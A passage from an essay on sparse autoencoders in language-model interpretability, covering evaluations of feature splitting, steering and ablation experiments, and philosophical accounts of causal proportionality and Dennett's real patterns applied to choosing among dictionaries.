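Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built such a standard in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used a task that GPT-2 Small performs well and that other researchers had already analyzed. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The earlier work had found that the model does this using three variables: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

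Since Makelov and colleagues knew all three values for every prompt, they could compute a direction for each value without an SAE. For "the single name is Mary", they averaged the activations $\mathbf{a}$ over the prompts where this is true and subtracted the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{single name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

They call the full set of these vectors a *supervised dictionary*. To change Mary to John, they subtracted $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $\mathbf{u}_{\text{John}}$. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a prompt containing John in Mary's place.

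The SAEs had to make the same edits by removing one latent and adding another. Makelov and colleagues picked whichever latents brought the activation closest to its target, regardless of what the latents seemed to mean, so an SAE that divided the information differently could still succeed. But an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could also pass, by replacing the whole activation. Similarly, a dictionary of nine coloured shapes can change a square's colour only by replacing the square too. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

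SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs with three active latents came close to it. The researchers trained these SAEs only on prompts from the task, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse. On a second task, in which GPT-2 must complete a date with a later year, exchanging two latents produced the same prediction as the real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% when the researchers changed nothing.

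As a control, Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder directions at their random starting values, and its edits became much less accurate. So on this task, training made the latents better than arbitrary directions for controlling the model's variables. But *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) cites an experiment on a different editing task in which trained SAEs and frozen random ones scored almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.73.

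### Ten latents for a variable with two values

The names can appear in only two orders, so two latents would be enough to represent the order. In one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the SAEs consistently used ten or more. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with the same name order. The groups hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues found no clear meaning in them.

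Chance does not fully explain these fragments, because SAEs trained with different seeds or data produced fragments more alike than chance would predict. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data made of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. They compared the best SAE with one latent per cloud to an SAE with 1,000 latents, with directions drawn at random from the same data. The larger SAE could reach a lower loss at every strength of the L1 penalty they considered, and more training data would not change this. Here, as in Dorrell's result, splitting is a consequence of the objective.

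An earlier analysis of the task, which did not rely on an SAE, found that the model uses the order of the names. This is evidence for the broad variable, and the fragments have no such support. Makelov and colleagues caution that the split may not be a failure, because a two-valued variable may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. But later layers need not use the sparsest description. A realist would have to show that some of the model's behaviour depends on which fragment is active before counting the fragments as features of the network.

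The same attention head also uses information that the SAEs largely missed. It represents both names, and removing either name's representation changes the gap between the model's scores for the two names by about 0.5, from a normal average of about 3.3. SAEs with up to 8,192 latents had a matching latent for most of the 216 names when the name occurred once, but for no more than 22 when it was the repeated name. The vectors for repeated names are slightly shorter, and when the researchers shrank the vectors for names that occur once, the SAEs had latents for more of the repeated names. The lack of a latent for a property is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, even when the SAE has plenty of latents.

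### How reliable steering is on ordinary text

The names task uses a few fixed sentence patterns. Ronge and colleagues tested latents on more varied text, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer. They reproduced Anthropic's basic results. One latent in layer 18 is active on words related to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and steering in the opposite direction removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

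Other latents behaved less predictably. At a steering strength of 1, a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a strength of 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. A latent labelled as about pigeons made the model name the American robin as its example of a bird. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers one explanation for such results. Some latents mainly track the input while others mainly affect the output, so a latent that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering the model towards it.

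Steering also served as an independent check on one latent's label and showed that it was wrong. The latent was described as "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This result fits the latent's activity but not its description.

Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, which may be pieces of one broader latent. For each latent, Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases that fitted its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for café culture. The intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of phrases. One latent, labelled as being about wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". An analyst who relied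 on the labels would believe that the SAE had divided coffee into five topics, but the real divisions were different or hard to find.

These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues do not estimate how common such failures are. They also generated the steered texts by random sampling with one fixed seed, so a small disturbance could have changed which sport the model named. Even so, the results show that a single successful or failed demonstration proves little about what a latent represents.

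### Why a broad latent and its parts steer alike

None of these experiments compares a broad latent with the narrower ones that replace it in a larger dictionary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) comes closer, with a comparison of Llama Scope SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents that keeps the model, layers, texts and steering method the same. But that comparison tests whether predictions of unwanted side effects depend on dictionary size, not whether a broad latent and the narrower ones that replace it have the same effects on the model.

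Simple geometry suggests that a direct comparison could also be uninformative. Suppose that three narrow latents for base64 text share a direction $\mathbf{s}$, and that each also has a private part $\mathbf{p}_i$. All four of these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the decoder directions are

$$\mathbf{d}_i = 0.9\,\mathbf{s} + 0.436\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

The average of the three is

$$\frac{\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 + \mathbf{d}_3}{3} = 0.9\,\mathbf{s} + 0.145\,(\mathbf{p}_1 + \mathbf{p}_2 + \mathbf{p}_3)$$

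The average of the narrow latents has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $\mathbf{s}$. If the broad latent in the smaller dictionary points along $\mathbf{s}$, steering with that latent or with the average gives the later layers nearly the same vector, so if one intervention succeeds, the other almost certainly will too. GPT-2's weekday latent lies close to the average of the latents for individual days, so the two interventions are practically identical. Even one narrow latent has a similarity of 0.9 with $\mathbf{s}$ and will have much of the same effect.

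Steering a model into writing base64 therefore cannot settle whether the network has one feature for base64 or three narrower ones. A better test changes the private parts while leaving the shared part alone. Subtracting one narrow latent and adding another does this, because the shared part cancels:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 - \mathbf{d}_2 = 0.436\,(\mathbf{p}_1 - \mathbf{p}_2)$$

If the first latent is for digits and the second for letters, this swap should change whatever the model does differently after digits. If it changes nothing across a wide range of outputs, the later computation probably doesn't use the distinction, even if the SAE clearly separates digits from letters.

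Chanin and colleagues could separate the shared and private parts in a real model because they had found the shared "starts with S" direction with a probe trained on labels. Nearly all of the "short" latent's influence on spelling came from that direction. The three base64 latents in the example are not enough to recover their shared direction $\mathbf{s}$, since no combination of them gives $\mathbf{s}$ without some of the private parts.

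The weights of later layers offer another way to tell broad features from narrow ones. A neuron in a later layer multiplies the activation by a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and adds up the results. If $\mathbf{w}$ points along $\mathbf{s}$, each of the three latents contributes 0.9 at full strength, so the neuron responds to base64 regardless of its kind. If $\mathbf{w}$ points along $\mathbf{p}_1$, the first latent contributes 0.436 and the other two contribute nothing. A network can contain both neurons and so use the broad feature in one place and a narrow one in another.

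A neuron that adds up three narrow features with equal weight is harder to recognise, because it too receives the same input from all three latents. The shortest weight vector that achieves this points along the average of the three directions. The neuron therefore also responds to each private part, at about 16% of its response to $\mathbf{s}$, whereas a neuron that reads only the shared direction would not respond to the private parts at all. To detect the difference, researchers would have to push the activation along $\mathbf{p}_1$ alone and measure a small response to a state that the network may never produce by itself.

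### Why ablating one narrow latent misleads

Ablation has a different weakness. In a large dictionary, the latents for base64 digits and base64 letters share a part, and ablating the digit latent removes that part only on tokens where the digit latent is active. The letter latent still supplies it on other tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how language models represent the characters they play, warns that ablating one piece of a split representation can leave the others intact. In its preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour known to go with it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out more generally that if a network stores some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, tests that remove one component at a time will systematically miss those kinds.

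*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a network trained on data from a neutrino detector. It trained SAEs from four seeds and measured how removing latents changed the network's prediction of its own error, on a logarithmic scale.

| Latents removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | +0.310 | +0.193 | +0.295 | +0.612 |
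| A whole family of related latents | +0.775 | +0.837 | +1.012 | +0.805 |

The effect of the single latent varies by a factor of about three between seeds, while the effect of the family varies by a factor of about 1.3. So the family's effect seems to be mostly a property of the network, and each latent's share of it depends much more on the training run. These SAEs differ in seed, not size, but the same comparison would be worth making for a broad latent and all its successors in a larger dictionary.

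How an SAE is trained can affect the result of an ablation, even for very simple latents. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated latents that respond to a single word and its variants. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, this significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 layers. But with Llama Scope SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions in 96 to 98% of cases. Ablating latents from other kinds of SAE did more lasting damage. An analyst could therefore conclude either that the model needs a feature or that it has a substitute, depending on which SAE supplied the latent.

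### The cause that fits the effect

If better experiments show that both the shared direction and the private parts make a difference, the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of *proportionality* gives a way to choose which level to call the cause. The best cause is just specific enough to account for the effect. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) presents the idea through a version of Yablo's best-known example, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. It is true that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, but it is better to say that it pecked because the target was red, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one.

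The proportional cause in the base64 case likewise depends on the effect being explained. If the effect is that the model predicts more base64, the proportional cause is "base64". "Digits in base64" is too specific, because letters would have had the same effect. Bricken and colleagues' digit latent differs from their letter latent in giving a low probability to another digit. If that low probability is the effect to explain, "digits in base64" is the better cause, because "base64" also covers letters and is therefore too broad.

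An effect has a broad cause if it depends on $\mathbf{s}$ but not on the private parts, and a narrow cause if it changes when an analyst swaps one private part for another. Neither the dictionary with one base64 latent nor the one with three has the right level of detail for both kinds of effect.

### Relative to the effect or to the analyst

The proportional cause therefore varies with the effect, so it depends on the analyst only through the choice of which effect to explain. Once the effect is fixed, the network's weights determine whether exchanging digits for letters would change it, and training a larger SAE does not change those weights. Similarly, if the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, "scarlet" would have been the right answer regardless of anyone's preference.

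The network also determines some effects without an analyst having to choose them. Each neuron in a later layer responds to some changes in the activation and not to others. If one neuron responds to all base64 and another only to digits, both the broad and the narrow feature play a role in the computation, whatever an analyst chooses to measure. This is a problem for the view that features are unique or atomic, but it supports the claims that they exist and that the network uses them.

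When effects are a matter of degree, the analyst again has to choose how large a difference matters. Suppose that further base64 text is 95% likely after a digit and 97% likely after a letter. "Base64" is a good enough cause if two percentage points don't matter and too broad if they do. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that methods for tracing causes in networks often set this threshold arbitrarily. The network determines the percentages but the analyst sets the threshold, so borderline cases depend partly on the analyst. Almost any reasonable threshold would register a difference as large as that between a pigeon that pecks at every shade of red and one that pecks only at scarlet.

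Proportionality also compares only the causes that someone has proposed. An analyst who takes candidates from an SAE with no latent for repeated names will miss that cause, although the supervised dictionary shows that GPT-2 uses repeated names. The SAE's dictionary size, sparsity and training text can therefore affect which causes an analyst considers, even when they don't affect which of those causes fits best.

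Woodward reads proportionality as a standard for good explanations, while others take Yablo to be describing causation itself. On Woodward's reading, "scarlet" and "red" both cause the pecking, and "red" is just the better one to mention. A realist can then accept both a broad feature and its narrower successors, if each passes its own test. If proportionality is instead a condition for being a cause, each effect has a cause at only one level, but different effects in the same network can have causes at different levels.

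Different uses therefore need different amounts of detail. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions for a concept, while changing one piece of the model's knowledge requires separating the individual directions within the group. An analyst could reduce base64 in the output using the broad latent or the average of the narrow ones, but changing what the model predicts after a digit requires finding the component specific to digits, which the broad latent doesn't contain.

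## Real patterns and more than one correct decomposition

Anyone who accepts several dictionaries as correct needs grounds for calling others incorrect. A test from Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) might help, although he designed it for a dispute about whether beliefs exist. Dennett rejected the choice between treating beliefs as physical things in the head and treating them as fictions. People predict each other's behaviour well by talking about beliefs, so behaviour must contain some order that this talk captures, which Dennett called a *real pattern*. In his account, the data determine whether a pattern exists, but an observer may choose which of several patterns to follow.

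### Bars, noise and compression

Dennett's first example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, which makes five black bars. It also changed some dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest picture to 50% in the noisiest. The bars are obvious at 1% and still visible at 25%, but at 50% nobody could tell the picture from random dots.

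Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the *bit map*. A sender can often use fewer bits by giving a rule and a list of exceptions, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except dots 57 and 88". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of that description.

The saving depends on how the sender lists the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits. With 1% noise there are nine exceptions, so the list takes 90 bits. With 25% noise there are 225, and the list takes 2,250 bits, which is longer than the bit map even though the bars are plainly visible. A better code goes through the dots in order and uses very little space for those that fit the rule. If a share *p* of the dots are exceptions, the best such code needs an average of

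$$900 \times H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, plus a few to state the rule.

| Share of dots changed | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

The picture with 25% noise therefore has a real pattern, although a clumsy code would miss it. With 50% noise, the rule saves nothing.

Dennett also rules out the shortcut of naming the six pictures A to F and sending only the letter, because the receiver would need a list of what the letters stand for. A system able to name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long. An SAE with one latent per data point has the same problem, because it describes each activation with a single name and leaves the rest of the information in the dictionary.

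### Gliders and cells

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. The only rule is that, at each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell turns off or stays off.

Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four steps, reappears one square away diagonally. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 100 squares away after 400 steps. Applying the rule to every cell on a 200 by 200 grid would take 16 million updates to reach the same answer. But the prediction can fail, because stray cells in the glider's path can destroy it.

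Each cell has a fixed place, so nothing moves at the level of cells, but at the level of gliders things move, collide and consume each other. Dennett also describes an arrangement of about ten trillion cells that works as a computer and plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict what the cells would do by working out a good chess move. Descriptions in terms of cells, gliders and chess can all be correct, and the last two are useful because they leave out so much detail.

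These levels do not compete, because gliders are made of cells and the rule for cells explains how gliders behave. Two dictionaries for the same layer are not related as whole and parts, so another of Dennett's examples fits them better.

### Two bettors and two thermometers

Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the simple rule of ten black and ten white, and accepts that a third of the dots will not fit. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated rule that fails only 5% of the time. If Brown claims that only the complicated pattern is real, Jones can answer that the simple one also makes money.

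Jones may even make more money than Brown. In even bets of one dollar, Jones wins 67% of the time and gains an average of 34 cents per bet, while Brown gains 90 cents. If Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can bet three times as often, Jones earns $1.02 for every 90 cents Brown earns. Which rule is better depends on how much money errors lose and how long the calculations take. But preferring a rule doesn't make it profitable, and Dennett notes that nobody has become rich by betting on astrology.

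Such rivals may always differ only in wording. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A fixed formula converts every reading on one scale to the other, so 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature and the two readings don't conflict.

Dennett thought this analogy too weak. He imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who interpret the beliefs of a woman named Ella. Their accounts agree in general but differ on important cases. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Each interpreter sometimes predicts wrongly and treats those failures as noise, and both may do equally well over many years. Dennett concluded that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same behaviour, with no deeper fact to make one account the true one. He still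 thought some interpretations were bad, such as one whose defender must invent ever stranger beliefs to explain away Ella's behaviour.

Some differences between SAEs are like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. An analyst can list the latents in another order, or double a decoder direction and halve its coefficient, and a fixed rule will convert one description into the other. But dictionaries of 768 and 98,304 latents reconstruct the same activation with different errors, and no rule can use the smaller dictionary's coefficients alone to recover what it leaves out.

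The six latents for individual colours and shapes and the nine for their combinations are an intermediate case. If every input shows one shape in one colour, a fixed rule converts "blue square" into "blue" plus "square" and back. But if the training data contain no blue squares, the two dictionaries make different predictions about a new picture of a blue square, so they are no longer two notations for the same pattern.

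### Counting bits for GPT-2

The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small show how a larger dictionary increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. If the *D* latents in a dictionary are numbered, identifying one takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so identifying all the latents active on a token takes about $L0 \times \log_2 D$ bits.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error | Bits to name the active latents |
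|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 337 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 491 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 596 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 661 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 728 |

The smallest dictionary is like Jones's rule, because it takes few resources to use and treats more of the activation as noise. The largest is like Brown's, because it has less than half the error but takes more than twice the resources to use.

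This count includes the order in which the sender lists the latents, which the receiver does not need. Leaving it out saves about 134 bits for the small dictionary and 180 for the large one, reducing the totals to roughly 202 and 548. Shorter codes for common latents would reduce them further. But the sender must also transmit the coefficients. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) allow 7 bits for each coefficient in a GPT-2 SAE. At that rate, the coefficients add 246 bits for the small dictionary and 307 for the large one, bringing the totals to about 449 and 855.

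The receiver also needs the dictionary, whose size matters less when there is more data to describe. Each decoder direction in this layer has 768 numbers, so at 8 bits per number the small dictionary takes about 4.7 million bits and the large one about 604 million. Leask and colleagues trained each SAE on 300 million tokens, and over that many tokens even the large dictionary adds only 2 bits per token. Over a sample of one million tokens, it would add 604 bits per token, compared with 5 for the small one.

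Both totals are far below the 5,376 bits that Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate for sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly. But that comparison is too easy, because the dictionaries give only an approximation. Any code can save bits by being less accurate. A standard result in information theory gives the most that an ideal general-purpose code could need to reduce an average squared error from *V* to *E* in a space of 768 dimensions:

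$$\frac{768}{2}\,\log_2\frac{V}{E}$$

Reducing the error from 2.72 to 1.14 would therefore take at most 482 bits, even if what the small dictionary missed were pure noise, spread equally in every direction. The large dictionary uses about 406 more bits than the small one, which is only 76 fewer than this worst case. An ideal general-purpose code would also need fewer than 482 bits if the errors were larger in some directions than in others. So most of the improvement could come from using more bits, whatever the structure of the activations, and the fall in error alone is weak evidence that the large dictionary has found much additional pattern.

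### Choosing a dictionary by description length

The trade between accuracy and length suggests a way to rank dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the *minimum description length* principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. The analyst first sets the largest acceptable error, which can be an error in the reconstruction or in the language model's predictions. Among the SAEs that stay within it, the best is the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits. If each coefficient takes *B* bits, the cost per token is at most about

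$$L0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A very small dictionary usually needs many active latents to stay within the permitted error, which lengthens the description. A very large one needs few, but each takes more bits to identify. A dictionary of intermediate size should give the shortest description.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with an extreme dictionary that has one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report that it would require 13,993 bits. But their formula gives about 2,006, because identifying one such sequence takes 1,999 bits and the coefficient takes 7. The published figure equals the product of these two numbers, but the formula adds them.

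The correction makes an extreme dictionary, with one latent for each of 300 million training activations, look less absurd. Naming a latent would take only 28 bits, so this dictionary would do better still if we ignored the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Counting them rules it out, because each latent's direction takes as many numbers to send as the activation it stands for, so memorising the activations saves nothing.

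Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different sizes and sparsity settings but the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and fragments, while large ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because nothing in the procedure rewarded strokes, although the result comes from images and not from a language model's activations.

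The principle can also discourage splitting. Suppose that two properties each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other, and that the code treats every latent separately. With one latent for each property, recording which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per input. Using three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", would reduce L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but take 0.954 bits. A sparsity penalty would therefore favour three latents, while description length would favour two. If both properties occurred together in 8% of inputs, the three latents would take only 0.685 bits, so description length would favour them too.

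For hierarchies, the answer depends on the code. Suppose animals appear in 10% of inputs and half of them are birds. Separate codes for an "animal" latent and a "bird" latent take 0.755 bits per input. Replacing "animal" with "animal other than a bird" reduces this to 0.573, so minimizing description length would favor absorption. But a sender could first say whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 0.569 bits and keeps the broad latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend SAEs with such a tree structure.

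In the coloured-shapes example, choosing a different code can reverse the ranking of the two dictionaries, even though the network stays the same. If all nine combinations are equally common and the code treats each latent separately, the six latents take 5.51 bits per input and the nine take 4.53. A code that accounts for which latents occur together needs $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits with either dictionary, because both identify the same nine cases. The six-latent dictionary then gives the shorter total description, because it has fewer directions to send.

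Description length therefore gives a best dictionary only after the analyst has chosen a code, a precision for the coefficients, a measure of error and a tolerance. If an error of 2.72 is acceptable, the shortest description among the GPT-2 dictionaries comes from the one with 768 latents. If the error must not exceed 1.14, only the largest qualifies. (A proper search would also vary the sparsity at each size, so these are not necessarily the best dictionaries for either tolerance.)

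A realist could still hope that one dictionary size gives the shortest description over a wide range of tolerances and codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the entropy of an SAE's coefficients changed direction at the correct number of features in artificial data. They saw a similar turn in description length on MNIST, but tested only one tolerance. If the turn stayed at the same dictionary size when the tolerance changed, that would be good evidence that a dictionary of that size best describes the data. If it moved, each tolerance would have its own best dictionary. The analyst would choose the tolerance, but not which dictionary gives the shortest description at that tolerance.

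### Patterns of what?

Too many patterns pass the compression test. Suppose someone describes the bars in the cleanest of Dennett's pictures but places each one dot too far to the right. This description gets nine dots wrong in each row of ninety, or 10%. Listing the errors takes at most about 422 bits, so the description and the list together are still much shorter than the bit map, and the misplaced bars count as a real pattern. A similar argument applies to almost any data with some order, because people can divide it into pattern and noise in countless ways.

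SAEs face the same problem, because clustering and SAEs trained on random networks can also shorten the description of activations. Dennett could accept that these are real patterns but ask what they are patterns of. A dictionary for a random network may correctly describe patterns that come from the text, without describing anything the network has learned.

Dennett warns against counting everything that one can define. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that helps people predict how the object will move. The centre of the smallest sphere that can enclose all the socks he has ever lost exists in the same sense, but is useless. Directions in activation space are also easy to define, so an analyst who claims that a direction is a feature has to show what it helps to predict.

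A second objection is that a description of the activations may have little to do with how the network uses them. Dennett produced pictures of similar bars by a different process. He scattered dots loosely around five centres, then sharpened the edges by repeatedly setting neighbouring dots to their majority colour. Nothing in this process specified ten black dots followed by ten white ones, so the bars, though real, were a poor guide to what had made them.

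The test can also reject features that the network uses. In Bushnaq's hypothetical model of animals and attributes, the network uses fifty attributes, but describing an activation by them takes as many numbers as the activation itself. The description saves nothing unless most attributes are close to zero.

The best reply is to include the network's responses in the data. A circuit that reads size has one connection when described by attributes and a thousand when described by animals, so attributes shorten the description of the computation, though not of the activations. Dennett's account allows for this, since he held that a pattern that supports predictions is also a cause, which people can test by changing things. His example is a sign offering a free lunch, which would attract more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning would affect the crowd's size more than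 changing its colour. Experiments that swap one narrow latent for another test a dictionary in the same way.

A third worry is that accepting several patterns turns realism into *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. Dennett declined to say which label fitted his view. He held that a pattern is something an observer could in principle recognise, and that choosing between equally good accounts of Ella is a practical matter. But he also held that patterns exist before anyone notices them. For example, if the dots of one of the noisy pictures are converted into hexadecimal digits, people can no longer see the bars, but the data still contain them.

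The worry is less serious for neural networks than for Ella. Dennett's claim that no deeper fact decides between the two accounts applies as long as the interpreters stay at the level of beliefs. They might predict what she will do by looking at the details of her brain, but they would no longer be describing her in terms of beliefs. Researchers who compare dictionaries can examine a network's weights and still be studying features, since they want to know which directions later layers read. Examining the weights can refute one dictionary and support another. If it supports both, there is evidence from the network itself for accepting more than one.

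### Stricter tests

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross propose a stricter test. A real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions about cases beyond the data in which someone first found it. It must also be *non-redundant*, meaning that giving it up would lose information that a more economical pattern does not supply.

Projectibility excludes the memorising dictionary, which has no latents for new activations. It also favours separate latents for colour and shape, which can represent a new combination of the two. Non-redundancy excludes the misplaced bars, because they add nothing once the correct rule is available. Their errors all fall in regular columns, and anyone who describes those columns has in effect found the correct bars.

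It is harder to decide whether a broad latent is redundant. If a large dictionary has a latent for every known breed of dog, an analyst can work out when "dog" should be active by checking whether any of them is. The small dictionary's "dog" latent then seems redundant unless it supports predictions that the breed latents don't. It would do so if a circuit also responded to a new breed because it reads a direction common to all dogs. Ladyman and Ross also measure economy partly by how much calculation a description requires, so a broad latent may be worth keeping if it replaces a search through hundreds of narrow ones.

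Under this requirement, a narrow latent among the 98,304 is redundant if it only combines two broad ones and the combination makes no difference to any later computation, even if the latent reduces L0. Some latents in a dictionary may therefore belong to a real pattern while others do not, so an analyst has to apply the test to groups of latents as well as to whole dictionaries.

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse questions the link between simplicity and compression in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), arguing that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's view of a high-level model as a compressed version of detailed data. The bars illustrate one difficulty. The description "ten black, ten white" is short partly because it omits which dots are exceptions. A description may be short because it captures the order in the data or merely because it leaves most of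 the data out. The 768-latent dictionary is shorter than the larger one for both reasons, and we cannot separate them using L0 and dictionary size.

According to the website Geometry Matters, Millhouse also argues that a pattern is less likely to be real if connecting it to the system requires a more complex interpretation. This counts against interpreting a rock as a computer that plays chess. Someone could do so with a complicated enough rule for translating the rock's states, but the rule itself would have to supply the chess moves.

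An ordinary SAE does fairly well by this standard, because it computes each latent from one weighted sum and a cutoff. A latent's interpretation in words can be much more complex. "Starts with S" is a short label, but with absorption the accurate label is "starts with S, except for *short* and some other words". The fragments that Makelov and colleagues found for the order of two names have no known short description. Judged by simplicity, some levels of detail are therefore better than others.

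It also brings back some dependence on the analyst, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another. For example, a direction that corresponds to no English word needs a long explanation in English, but it is a single vector in the network's own terms. Complexity theorists can prove that changing the language alters the length of every description by no more than a fixed amount. That amount matters little for large collections of data, but it could be larger than the difference between two labels for a latent. For questions about what the network uses, the number of connections in a circuit is a better measure of simplicity than the number of words in a label.

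### An exchange about language models

Linguists and philosophers applied Dennett's idea to language models in a 2026 debate in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that grammatical structure is a real pattern, both in people and in neural networks. Terms such as "subject" help linguists predict which sentences people and models will produce or accept. Futrell and Mahowald think this makes the structure real even if a more detailed theory of brains or networks does not include it.

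They connect this with how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which requires it to compress earlier text into a form useful for prediction. They illustrate what makes this possible with the number 3227/555, or 5.8144144144..., in which 144 repeats forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can find the millionth digit without calculating all the earlier ones. In their view, grammar gives language a similar, though much less exact, regularity.

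They don't treat this as a reason to stop looking inside the models. They describe several levels, with weights and activations at the bottom, circuits that roughly compute properties such as "singular subject" above them, and grammar at the top. Finding such circuits would show how a network implements grammar, but the grammar could be real without them. This position resembles Dennett's view of beliefs. It is much weaker than what realists about features want, because a feature is supposed to be something in the network's activations and not only a pattern in its behaviour.

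Two commentaries question the account. In the first, as Futrell and Mahowald describe it, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They also ask whether the account has the relationship backwards, since a simple rule produces complicated patterns in the Game of Life, whereas in linguistics the underlying system is complicated and the theory that describes it is comparatively simple.

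Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although they may never have thought about it, so probably no single item in the brain corresponds to that belief. The belief still helps to explain what they say. A pattern can therefore be simple and real even if the mechanism that produces it is complicated and has no part that matches it. This reply works for grammar, but it does not show that a latent is a feature. A latent that corresponded to nothing in the activations or weights might describe the model's behaviour, but it would not be a feature in the sense at issue.

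The philosopher Raphaël Millière accepts that linguistic structure is a real pattern but wants more from the study of mechanisms. In his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, he treats algorithms as a special class of real patterns, causal models that still predict correctly when researchers intervene on the network. He recognises that any network implements any algorithm under a sufficiently contrived translation, so he allows only fairly simple ones, such as linear changes of the activation space followed by grouping similar states. He also requires the algorithm to predict what the network does on unfamiliar inputs and under new interventions.

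These conditions combine the demands for projectibility and for a simple interpretation, and researchers can apply them almost unchanged to dictionaries. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the programme but are less confident that it will identify one algorithm as the real one. Networks spread their computations over many parts and often compute only approximately, and an interpretability method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there. They suggest that researchers may have to accept "shades of gray". The two positions are compatible, because Millière's conditions can rule out many candidates and still leave more than one. Approximate computation makes it more likely that several will meet the conditions to different degrees.

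### When two dictionaries are both real

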